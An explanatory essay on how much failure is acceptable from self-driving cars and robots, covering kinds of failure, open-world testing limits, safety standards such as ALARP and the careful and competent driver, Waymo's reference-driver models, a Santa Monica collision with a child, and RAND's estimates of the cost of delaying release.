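# Acceptable failure in self-driving vehicles and robots, and whether safety culture can replace exhaustive testing

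## What counts as a failure, and what makes the road an open world?

A self-driving car is driven entirely by hardware and software that engineers call an automated driving system, or ADS. They build each ADS to work within stated limits, such as particular cities, speeds and kinds of weather. Robotaxis, ride-hailing cars with an ADS in place of a driver, already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Mobile robots that move goods through warehouses, clean floors or deliver parcels raise a similar problem. Somebody has to decide when a car or robot is safe enough to release, but no programme of tests can cover everything it will meet, so every one is released with failures that nobody has found yet.

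People can judge the result very differently. In November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was reporting 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That same month California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Both judgments can be right, because Waymo counted crashes and left freeways out of its comparison, while the DMV acted on repeated drives into active construction zones, which Waymo says caused no collisions or injuries. Whether such a drive is a failure depends on how failure is defined.

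### How the machine drives

An automated driving system (ADS) repeats the same cycle many times a second. Its software combines a detailed stored map with measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to estimate what surrounds the car. It predicts where each of those things will be over the next few seconds, plans a path and a speed, and then acts through the steering, motor and brakes. The sensors then measure the new situation.

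An error early in the cycle spoils everything after it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi that followed a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The sensors detected both halves of the bus. The tracking software kept the front half and discarded the back half, so the planner had a clear road where there was in fact a bus, and the car drove into it. (Koopman is a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University; Widen teaches law at the University of Miami.)

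Driver assistance runs much of the same cycle and may steer and brake for miles at a stretch, but a person has to watch the road and take over when it goes wrong. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the driver was responsible for handling the unexpected, which the developer of an ADS can't do because there is no driver. Koopman and Widen cite a series of collisions with stopped and crossing vehicles under Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, where Tesla's position is that the driver should have avoided them.

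Robots perceive, predict, plan and act too, usually at lower speeds. A robot with an arm also touches things on purpose, so its planner cannot treat all contact as a collision to avoid.

### Five things that people call a failure

A failure is best defined broadly, as behaviour that breaks a safety requirement, whether or not it hurts anyone. In news reports and official filings, "failure" or a similar word refers to at least five different events, which should be kept separate.

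Carmakers are most familiar with component faults, such as a radar unit that stops returning data or a code defect that freezes the planner. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for such faults, defines a hazard as a source of harm from "malfunctioning behavior", meaning behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. The usual remedies are duplicate parts and self-checks. If the backup takes over in time and the car still meets its requirements, the fault has not caused a failure.

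A system can also misjudge a situation when every part is working. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The recall notice reported in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) says the cars may slow down but not stop after detecting standing water on faster roads. (For a robotaxi, a recall is mostly a software update with a formal report to the regulator.) The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, with an estimated defect rate of 100%. That rate would be unusual for a mechanical defect such as a cracked bolt, but it is normal for software because every car running the same program has the same flaw, whereas human drivers who misjudge floods don't all make the same mistake at once.

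ISO 21448, a companion standard, calls such a gap a functional insufficiency. Either the specification leaves out what the car should do, or the technology cannot do what the specification requires. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, robotaxis entered closed construction lanes around San Francisco in some cases because the software prioritised avoiding other hazards, and in others because it failed to recognise the work zone. An onlooker would have seen the same thing each time, but the first problem calls for better planning and the second for better perception.

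A self-driving car can also fail by breaking a traffic rule. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some had passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Nearly a year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened a query into whether the fix had worked; most of the violations came after the company said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Other violations are deliberate design choices. Koopman and Widen mention a Tesla feature that was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. This broke the law, and a recall followed, but it is hard to call it a malfunction under the ISO 26262 definition because the car did what its designers intended.

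Crash tables omit near misses, such as one the journalist Andrew Hawkins described in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). On 6 November 2026, highway patrol cars in San Francisco were conducting a traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them, when a Waymo tried to get past. It came very close to an officer and missed some of the officer's hand signals. Hawkins thought most human drivers would have had no trouble.

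Even a crash is not always a clear failure. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the company's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car detected the child at once and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 before contact, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigations are open. The car may well have met a requirement to brake as hard as possible once a child appears, but perhaps not a requirement to creep past double-parked cars near a school. A death can also occur with no evident failure of the ADS. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove off. The crash appears in the federal data behind a Tucson news report, *Data* (2026).

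One event can belong under several of these headings, because a component fault and a misjudgement are causes, while a near miss and a crash are outcomes. The kind of failure can also change during an event. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. Koopman and Widen allow that more defensive driving might have prevented the robotaxi's initial impact. The car's next actions are much harder to excuse. It stopped, its software lost track of the pedestrian underneath, and it pulled over to the side of the road with the pedestrian still there.

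Regulators have also had to choose what to count. For years California asked companies testing self-driving vehicles to report disengagements, or times when the automation switched off or a test driver took over. That number depends heavily on how nervous the test driver is. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes draft rules that would replace the annual disengagement report with reports of failures in the driving system itself, monthly from companies testing driverless cars and quarterly from those with a permit to deploy them.

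### A road has no fence

An industrial robot arm behind a fence works in a closed world. The engineer who installs it knows which parts will reach it, what positions they can be in and what path the arm will follow. A part can be missing or crooked, the gripper can drop a part, the power can fail, or someone can open the gate, which triggers a switch that stops the motors. Because the fence limits what can happen, a list of possible failures might fill a few pages, and the engineer can test each one.

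An open world is an operating environment whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. The road is one partly because driving conditions combine in so many ways. If a moment of driving is described by ten factors (weather, light, road layout, surface, speed, traffic density, the nearest road user, what that road user is doing, signals and roadworks), and each factor has ten possible values, there are ten billion combinations. Testing one per second, nonstop, would take about 317 years, and an eleventh such factor would make it take ten times as long. Waymo's entire record through June 2026 is 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver). Even if every mile had brought a new combination, that record would cover less than 3% of the ten billion.

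Even with ten billion cells, the grid is still a closed world, and testers know how to reduce the number of cells they need to test. Ten factors with ten values each contain only 4,500 pairs of values. A single test covers 45 of those pairs, and little more than a hundred well-chosen tests will cover every pair at least once. Those tests could miss a failure that needs three factors to coincide, but they make the problem manageable.

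The road is an open world because nobody can list all the factors that matter. Whoever drew up those ten would probably have left out smoke, wet concrete and downed power lines. The robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke may confuse its vehicles, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. One robotaxi got stuck in wet concrete, and another dragged downed power lines along a street. Koopman and Widen give a subtler example. If the training data contains too few people in yellow clothes, the software may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. Nobody had thought to vary clothing colour, and the software cannot detect that a factor is missing.

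They add that the remaining dangers may form a heavy tail, meaning a great many kinds of hazard, each very rare. As an invented example, if there were 10,000 kinds of hazard and each turned up once in a billion miles, a vehicle would meet one about every 100,000 miles. A developer who drove ten million test miles would meet about a hundred of them, nearly all different, and fixing every one would still leave about 99% of the hazard. Nobody knows how heavy the real tail is. If most of the danger came from a few common hazards, the same test miles would remove most of it.

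### What the person at the wheel used to do

Ordinary cars have always had a human driver to deal with the open world, and safety engineers have relied on that driver. Under ISO 26262, they rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how controllable it is. Controllability has usually meant the driver's chance of averting the harm, so it is unclear how to rate it for a car without a driver.

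Koopman and Widen divide the human driver's role into four jobs, and argue that all four now fall to the machine and its makers. One is coping with the unforeseen. Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to look for unknown hazards, but on the presumption that they will have found enough of them before release. UL 4600, a standard specifically for autonomous products, allows more for the possibility that they haven't, and requires developers to keep measuring safety in the field and to use what they learn to update the design.

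The driver also enforced the vehicle's operating limits. Similarly, the pilot, not the aircraft, is responsible for staying on the ground in a storm the aircraft cannot handle. An ADS has to detect by itself that it has left the conditions its developer planned for, even when the cause is a cloudburst on a day with a sunny forecast, and respond reasonably. Stopping, the obvious response, isn't always safe.

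Drivers also did a third job, which was to fit in with everybody else. San Francisco's emergency services logged at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Many of the cars had stopped, which kept them from hitting anything but left them in the way of fire engines. Fitting in also requires interpreting other people's behavior. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which the car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. The last job was to obey the law and ordinary ethical constraints, even where breaking them might reduce crashes.

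Companies have kept some remote staff to answer queries from vehicles that cannot interpret a scene. Hawkins points out that the delay in getting an answer matters on a freeway. At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres in a second. Koopman and Widen regard these staff as an interim measure because a large fleet has to operate with few of them.

Koopman and Widen propose changing the definition of safety. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the combination of the probability of physical harm and its severity. They would instead have developers satisfy a set of safety constraints, of which low risk is one, and would count a blocked fire engine as a loss even if nobody can show that a patient suffered. The case for this is strongest where a job the driver used to do is plainly still necessary and nobody has clearly taken it on, as with enforcing limits.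 It is weaker for another problem they list, that robotaxis draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. That effect could be real, but it is a matter for transport policy, and engineers can do little about it. The proposal also leaves open who sets the constraints, and developers who set their own could choose easy ones. Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers make all the same kinds of mistake, and they offer their definitions as the start of a discussion.

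Four terms come up throughout the argument over release. Validation is the gathering of evidence that a system is safe enough in the conditions where people will use it. A car can meet its written specification and still fail validation if the specification omits floods. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed the system. In November 2025 the California DMV approved a wider ODD for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento, according to a letter from Waymo (2026) to the state's utilities commission. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under UL 4600 the developer who writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means in it, so it matters a good deal who reviews it critically. Safety culture is the set of shared values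 and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as a launch date. Driving the car can't measure safety culture directly, because it is a property of the people who build and run the machine.

A developer who cannot list every situation a machine might face still has to decide whether to release it. How many failures, and of what kind, should the public accept from such a machine? What could justify putting it on the road when testing cannot establish whether it is safe enough to release?

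## How low must the failure rate be, and compared with whom?

Regulators do not expect self-driving cars never to crash. The British government calls that expectation unrealistic in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles it will apply to them. Someone therefore has to set an acceptable level of failure above zero. Several methods for doing so already exist, some borrowed from railways, factories and the criminal courts, and the same car can pass under one and fail under another.

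### The standards in use

A positive risk balance means that the ADS causes no more harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving recommended it in 2017 as a condition for licensing. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) gives a stricter version, in which the risk of injury and death must be lower than with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human. Comparing total harm can hide new dangers that the ADS introduces. A fleet that prevented a hundred drunk-driving deaths but caused ten other deaths by driving into floods would easily pass, and whether it should is a separate moral question.

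French railway engineers have long used a similar rule called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. This works well for replacing a metro line, because the old line has a known safety record and carries the same passengers over the same route. Self-driving vehicles have no such clearly comparable predecessor on the roads, and where the existing safety record is poor, the rule sets a low standard.

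British safety law starts from cost instead. Whoever creates a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this rule, which comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, a safety measure is compulsory unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The attraction is that developers can't stop improving a machine just because it is safer than human drivers. But ALARP sets no fixed number, and the developer usually knows far more than the regulator about what a fix would cost. Britain's workplace safety regulator therefore adds a ceiling of roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public, above which cost is no excuse. In America, nearly 40,000 people out of about 340 million die on the roads each year, a rate slightly above that ceiling.

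The usual standard in vehicle engineering is the absence of unreasonable risk. Since 1966 American law has directed the federal government to protect the public from unreasonable risk of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance. ISO 26262 defines safety in the same terms but leaves what counts as unreasonable to society's moral judgment, which makes the definition close to circular. The standard's advantage is that a regulator can apply it to one hazard at a time. It can order a fix to how self-driving cars handle flooded roads, for example, without first working out whether the fleet saves lives overall.

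Waymo and the California DMV were partly arguing from these two standards, Waymo from the balance of risk and the DMV from one particular hazard. In 2022, Waymo engineers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues observed in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that risk balance mostly applies to a system's aggregate performance and unreasonable risk to single events, and that nobody had made clear how the two relate.

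### The careful and competent driver

The remaining standard compares the machine with a "careful and competent" human driver. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this is already the legal benchmark for human driving in Britain. Driving that falls below it is careless driving, and driving that falls far below it is dangerous driving, both of which are offences.

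The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the benchmark to machines. It requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would have been without them. The Act therefore contains a positive risk balance as well as a standard for the individual vehicle.

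The government published its draft statement of what Britain's statutory standard means in practice on 17 June 2026. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards proactively, interacting safely with emergency services and staying within the system's design limits. The consultation closed on 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, reported that the final version would go to Parliament for approval in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a government letter, reported that ministers expect the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

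Ministers chose this standard after a long debate. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had proposed three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted machines to be safer than humans in general, but they agreed on little else. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought the standard was too low, while others thought developers might not reach it. People in government workshops liked the phrase more once they understood that it meant better than average.

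The Department for Transport also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. Britain has no large driverless fleet to provide the data, collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have struggled to record collisions reliably. A collision rate would also come too late to help an official decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The draft instead relies on how vehicles behave, on the reasoning that if each one drives as a careful and competent person would, the fleet will be as safe as such people are.

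That reasoning has a gap, because good behaviour in the situations an examiner thinks to check is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. A driving examiner can pass a learner with some confidence after watching them for less than an hour, because an adult who handles ordinary junctions well will probably also know not to drive into a flood. Waymo's robotaxis handled ordinary junctions very well, but Waymo had to recall them over their handling of floods.

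The standard is spreading anyway. In January 2026, a United Nations working party adopted draft global rules for automated driving and sent them to its parent forum for a decision in June. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules would require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The British government expected the related UN regulation to come into force in early 2027 if adopted, and gave consistency with it as one reason for not setting a higher standard.

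### The numbers in one unit

Some authorities have put figures on acceptable risk, but the different units make it hard to see how far apart the figures are. Federal estimates put American road deaths at about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, and early estimates for 2025 are lower. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Developers may use another measure if they can justify it. Aircraft designers work to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure.

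The table converts between hours and miles at an assumed average speed of 30 mph, at which a car covers 100 million miles in about 3.3 million hours. It also includes Britain, where vehicles travel about 335 billion miles a year and about 1,600 people a year die on the roads. One catastrophic failure is counted as one death.

| Benchmark | Deaths per hour | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles per death |
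|---|---|---|---|
| US roads, 2024 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 | 83 million |
| British roads | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.48 | 210 million |
| EU indicative figure | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 300 million |
| Aviation, per failure condition | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0033 | 30 billion |

At this speed the EU figure is less than a third of the American death rate, but only about 30% below the British one, so it does not demand superhuman driving by the standard of Europe's safer roads. The comparison depends on the assumed speed, because a limit per hour allows more deaths per mile for slower vehicles. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles for a city robotaxi averaging 15 mph, and 0.17 for a vehicle averaging 60 mph.

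The aviation figure, which is a hundred times lower than the EU's, applies to each failure condition separately, such as the loss of all flight controls. People who quote it as a target for cars often overlook this. Regulators arrived at it by allowing about one catastrophic accident from system failures in every ten million flight hours, and dividing that allowance among roughly a hundred possible failure conditions. The allowance for the whole aircraft was 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same number as the EU's, though an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people. The division works only if engineers can list the failure conditions. Developers of an ADS can do that for steering motors and power supplies, but not for everything the car might misunderstand in an open world.

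### Which human, in which car?

Every comparison with human driving depends on which drivers are chosen. The American average includes drunk drivers, and crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit account for about 30% of the country's road deaths. Removing those deaths lowers the rate from 1.2 to about 0.84 per 100 million miles, assuming that none of them would have happened if everyone had been sober and ignoring the few miles that drunk drivers cover. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than the average American driver, slightly more deadly than the sober American driver, and nearly twice as deadly as the average British driver.

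Subtracting bad habits from crash data is harder than that sum makes it look. Scanlon and colleagues cite research that found drivers who were not using their phones were more likely to be doing something else distracting. Taking away the phone therefore prevented fewer crashes than a comparison with perfect driving would predict. What counts as an attentive driver depends partly on choices made by whoever analyses the data.

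A professional is a more demanding comparison. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on automated lane keeping, is considering defining a "careful and competent" driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Participants in the British workshops suggested the advanced driving test as the standard. Few ordinary motorists would meet either standard, so a car could be much safer than the traffic around it and still not qualify.

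Death rates depend on the car as well as the driver. The average American car is more than twelve years old, and many lack automatic emergency braking, while robotaxis are recent models. If newer bodywork and airbags help robotaxi passengers survive crashes, they would also help passengers of a careful human driver in the same car, so that improvement is not due to the ADS. Comparing robotaxis with the existing mix of vehicles shows what happens when they replace average trips, but comparing them with humans in equivalent new cars is a better test of how well the software drives. Op den Camp and de Gelder's version of risk balance favors the comparison with newer cars, while GAMAB uses the existing mix.

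Under the draft British principles, any human data a developer uses should come from comparable locations and from drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the rules, so a record from the wide streets of Phoenix would not be enough by itself for London.

### Building a reference driver

Crash rates are little help in judging whether a good driver would have avoided a particular crash, so Waymo builds simulated drivers for that purpose. The best known is NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. A conflict is a situation that will end in a collision unless someone acts. Scanlon and colleagues describe NIEON as a consistently attentive driver who "does not exist in the human population".

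NIEON first estimates when an attentive person would respond, using a statistical model fitted to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. The delay depends on how quickly evidence builds up that something is wrong, so the response is slower when a car ahead brakes gently than when one swerves across the lane. The simulated driver then brakes or swerves as hard as people typically do in emergencies. Its deceleration rises at a rate of 30 m/s² per second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road.

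In 2022 the team tried it on simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, substituting the Waymo system for one of the drivers involved. Sixteen of the resulting scenarios required an emergency response to somebody else's action and left some chance of avoiding the crash. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with Waymo's system and by 84% with NIEON. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulator, and Waymo's system avoided two more collisions than NIEON.

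The comparison was also narrow by design. NIEON starts with the ADS's own speed and position at the moment the conflict begins, so if the ADS approached too fast, NIEON did too. The team acknowledged this and distinguished conflict avoidance (keeping a safe distance, slowing where something blocks the view) from collision avoidance, which is the emergency response after a conflict begins and the only part the comparison tests.

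In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a more ambitious model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. The simulated driver estimates the other car's distance and speed from its apparent size and how fast that size grows. It generates many possible paths for the other car, giving more weight to those that obey traffic rules, and checks its current plan against them. As the plan looks worse, a measure of surprise accumulates. Once this measure passes a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best by criteria that include avoiding a collision, staying in lane and not braking harder than necessary.

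In one simulated run, the car ahead braked suddenly and the simulated driver took 1.4 seconds to respond. Perceiving the braking took 0.6 seconds, accumulating enough surprise took another 0.6, and moving a foot to the brake took 0.2. Across 896 such runs, response times closely matched those in published studies of real drivers. The team also tested an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane and, without readjusting the model, a car failing to give way at an intersection.

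When the oncoming car crossed at a medium angle, so that neither side offered a clear escape, most human participants in a driving simulator crashed. The model crashed in 82.3% of runs, and allowing it to consider ten times as many plans cut that to 51.6%. For a psychologist the higher figure is a success, because people under pressure consider few options. It is less clear that a regulator should want it, because the model reproduces what ordinary participants did, while the law sets out what a careful and competent driver ought to do. The two may coincide in a half-second emergency, where nobody can reasonably expect more, but they can easily differ in how people drive beforehand.

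Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and presents it as a benchmark of careful and competent driving. The company says ReD can also represent how a good driver anticipates trouble and stays out of it, which would fill NIEON's largest gap. But the published tests all began with another vehicle doing something dangerous, and none involved a pedestrian. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, though outside researchers can check the code, which is available under a non-commercial licence.

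### A child outside a school

The gap mattered in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl. At about 8:30 am, the car had just dropped off a passenger by an elementary school and turned left into 24th Street. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, which earlier accounts had described as double-parked. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but still hit her. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

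The car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it touched her. Five days later, Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model was presumably NIEON, since the Delft paper had not yet appeared. If the estimate is right, the car hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with that human driving, which is a real benefit to her.

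At the braking values published for NIEON, the simulated human needs about 0.3 seconds of braking to slow from 17 mph to 14. Slowing from 17 to 6 at the same rate takes about 0.73 seconds. If the impact happens at the same place in both cases, the Waymo needed to start braking only about a quarter of a second before the simulated human.

A human driver with the same reactions could have hit the child more gently, or avoided her, by approaching more slowly. Waymo's account gives no reaction time, so this estimate assumes one second. For a driver at 17 mph to hit the child at 14, she must have appeared about 9.7 metres ahead. A driver approaching at 15 mph would have hit her at about 7 mph, nearly as gently as the Waymo did. At 14 mph the driver would just have stopped in time, and at 10 mph would have stopped with about 3.5 metres to spare. Assuming a reaction time of half a second or a second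 and a half changes the margins, but the driver at 10 mph stops in time in either case. The estimate is rough because it keeps the child's path and the distance fixed, but approaching a few miles per hour slower would have reduced the impact speed about as much as the machine's faster reaction did.

So the same car can pass one standard and fail the other. The Waymo did better than an attentive driver who was also going 17 mph would have, but worse than a cautious driver who had already slowed down, because that driver would not have hit the child. Philip Koopman argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the school drop-off and avoided the panic stop, or chosen another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

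Federal regulators are pursuing the same question. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and obeyed posted speed limits. Its speed is worth checking because the Waymo had left the 15 mph zone only about two seconds before the impact.

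The car was travelling at 17 mph, 8 mph under the limit, and many parents would have driven faster. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco says that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much worse. This is a good defence if the standard is the average driver, but it doesn't settle whether 17 mph was careful when children were getting out of a line of cars. Hindsight makes 10 mph look like the obvious choice, and a car that drove that slowly past every queue in the city would be a nuisance. Still, a school at drop-off time is a highly predictable hazard. Covering 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes nine seconds longer, a delay that would be hard to call grossly disproportionate under ALARP.

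The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026. Even when it does, regulators will still need to know how slowly a careful driver passes a school, and hardly anyone has measured that. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and rate their driving, and researchers turn the ratings into acceptable ranges. Its developers have so far demonstrated it only for following distance on highways. Using it on streets like 24th Street, at half past eight on a school morning, would give regulators an approach speed for the reference driver.

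## Does a lower overall toll make the remaining failures acceptable?

Holding a machine back until it drives better also leads to deaths, because people go on driving in the meantime. To estimate how many, Kalra and Groves of RAND, an American policy research institute, compared selling self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer (*The Enemy of Good*, 2017). In the long term, waiting did not save more lives under any of the conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

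### The price of waiting

Kalra and Groves used a simple model. The user chooses how fast total driving grows and how much safer ordinary cars become. For self-driving cars, the user chooses when they go on sale, how quickly they spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and how far owners can upgrade them. The model calculates yearly deaths with and without self-driving cars. Their documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, states that the model does not predict any of the inputs.

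RAND modeled 500 scenarios, and *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all miles driven 40 years after their introduction. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, so they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

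A rougher calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that without self-driving cars 40,000 Americans would die on the roads every year, and that the self-driving share of miles rises in a straight line to 80% and stays there. The number of lives saved each year is then 40,000 times that share times the fraction by which the cars are safer than humans. The table adds these up from 2020 to 2070, using RAND's slower adoption for cars released in 2020 and its faster adoption for the rest.

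| Release policy | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020, 10% safer, improving to 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer, never improving | 96,000 |
| 2026, already 90% safer | 835,000 |
| 2030, already 90% safer | 720,000 |
| 2040, already 90% safer | 432,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's because travel does not grow, but early release still saves nearly twice as many lives as waiting until 2040. Early release saves 840,000 lives, but only about 57,000 of them in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. The rest are saved later, by excellent cars that have had longer to spread. If the early cars never improved, they would save less than a quarter as many lives as the cars released in 2040. And if developers could make cars 90% safer with six years of testing, waiting would save almost as many lives as early release.

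The result therefore depends on ordinary road use improving the software much faster than testing can, as Kalra and Groves say. They found that waiting did about as well only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, a scenario they thought implausible.

That has since become easier to believe. Waymo's rider-only miles so far are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. If its reported 95% reduction in serious crashes holds up, a few thousand cars were enough to pass RAND's strictest threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because Waymo's figure leaves out freeways and RAND counted deaths rather than serious crashes. Waymo also learned a great deal on public roads, and a larger fleet may encounter hazards that a small one has not. But a regulator can evidently let a small fleet grow in stages, a middle course between selling the cars to everybody and keeping them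 off the road. Waymo's unsuccessful attempts to stop its cars passing school buses suggest that more miles don't guarantee improvement.

Both RAND policies also treat self-driving cars as the remedy for road deaths. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) object that promoters' talk of safety has largely silenced discussion of other solutions. RAND's model can include safer ordinary cars, which partly answers their objection, but its main comparison is between two dates for introducing self-driving cars. While Kalra did the research, her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, which was developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report, which was peer-reviewed.

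### Ten thousand children

Philip Koopman agrees that self-driving cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but considers this only a starting point. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that every car in America becomes self-driving tomorrow. Annual deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children in marked crosswalks in school zones, killed by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman stresses that he does not expect this to happen. He guesses that headlines about dead schoolchildren would overshadow any about the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks they should.

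About 1,100 children aged 14 or under now die on American roads each year, so the change would multiply children's deaths by about nine. A utilitarian, who judges a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare, might count years of life lost instead of deaths, since a child who dies loses more years. If today's average victim would have lived another 35 years and a child another 70, the annual loss would still halve, from 1.4 million years to 700,000. By that measure the change is an improvement, though a smaller one than the fall in deaths suggests.

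But those would not be the only two choices, because all the cars fail in the same way and engineers would know exactly what to repair. The public would be angry largely because nobody had made the cars stop at red lights. Suppose instead that no repair were possible and the choice were permanent. Bringing back human drivers would save nearly 9,000 children a year, but about 39,000 other people would die, and it is much less obvious that this would be right.

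The example also changes several things at once. The victims are children, they are on foot, the cars break the law, and the deaths all follow one pattern. If the 10,000 deaths fell on the same mix of people as today's and the cars had driven lawfully, few people would want to go back to 40,000. The thought experiment refutes the claim that a lower total is enough by itself, because almost anybody would demand changes to the cars in the example. It doesn't show which of its features matters most, or how many lives it is worth giving up to avoid each one. Koopman accepts that there may be such a tradeoff and writes that acceptance will start with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives while meeting other constraints", but he doesn't say how many fewer.

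### Several limits instead of one total

Koopman uses the term "risk hot spot" for a group of incidents that share an identifiable feature. Drunk driving is one for human drivers, and the industry often points out that computers don't drink. Computer drivers may have their own hot spots, such as driving into floods or endangering construction workers more than other people.

To rule these out, he borrows the idea of satisficing from the economist Herbert Simon. A designer sets a minimum for each requirement and accepts any design that meets them all, instead of improving a single score as far as possible. For example, people in an enclosed space need both air and water, and extra air does not make up for a lack of water.

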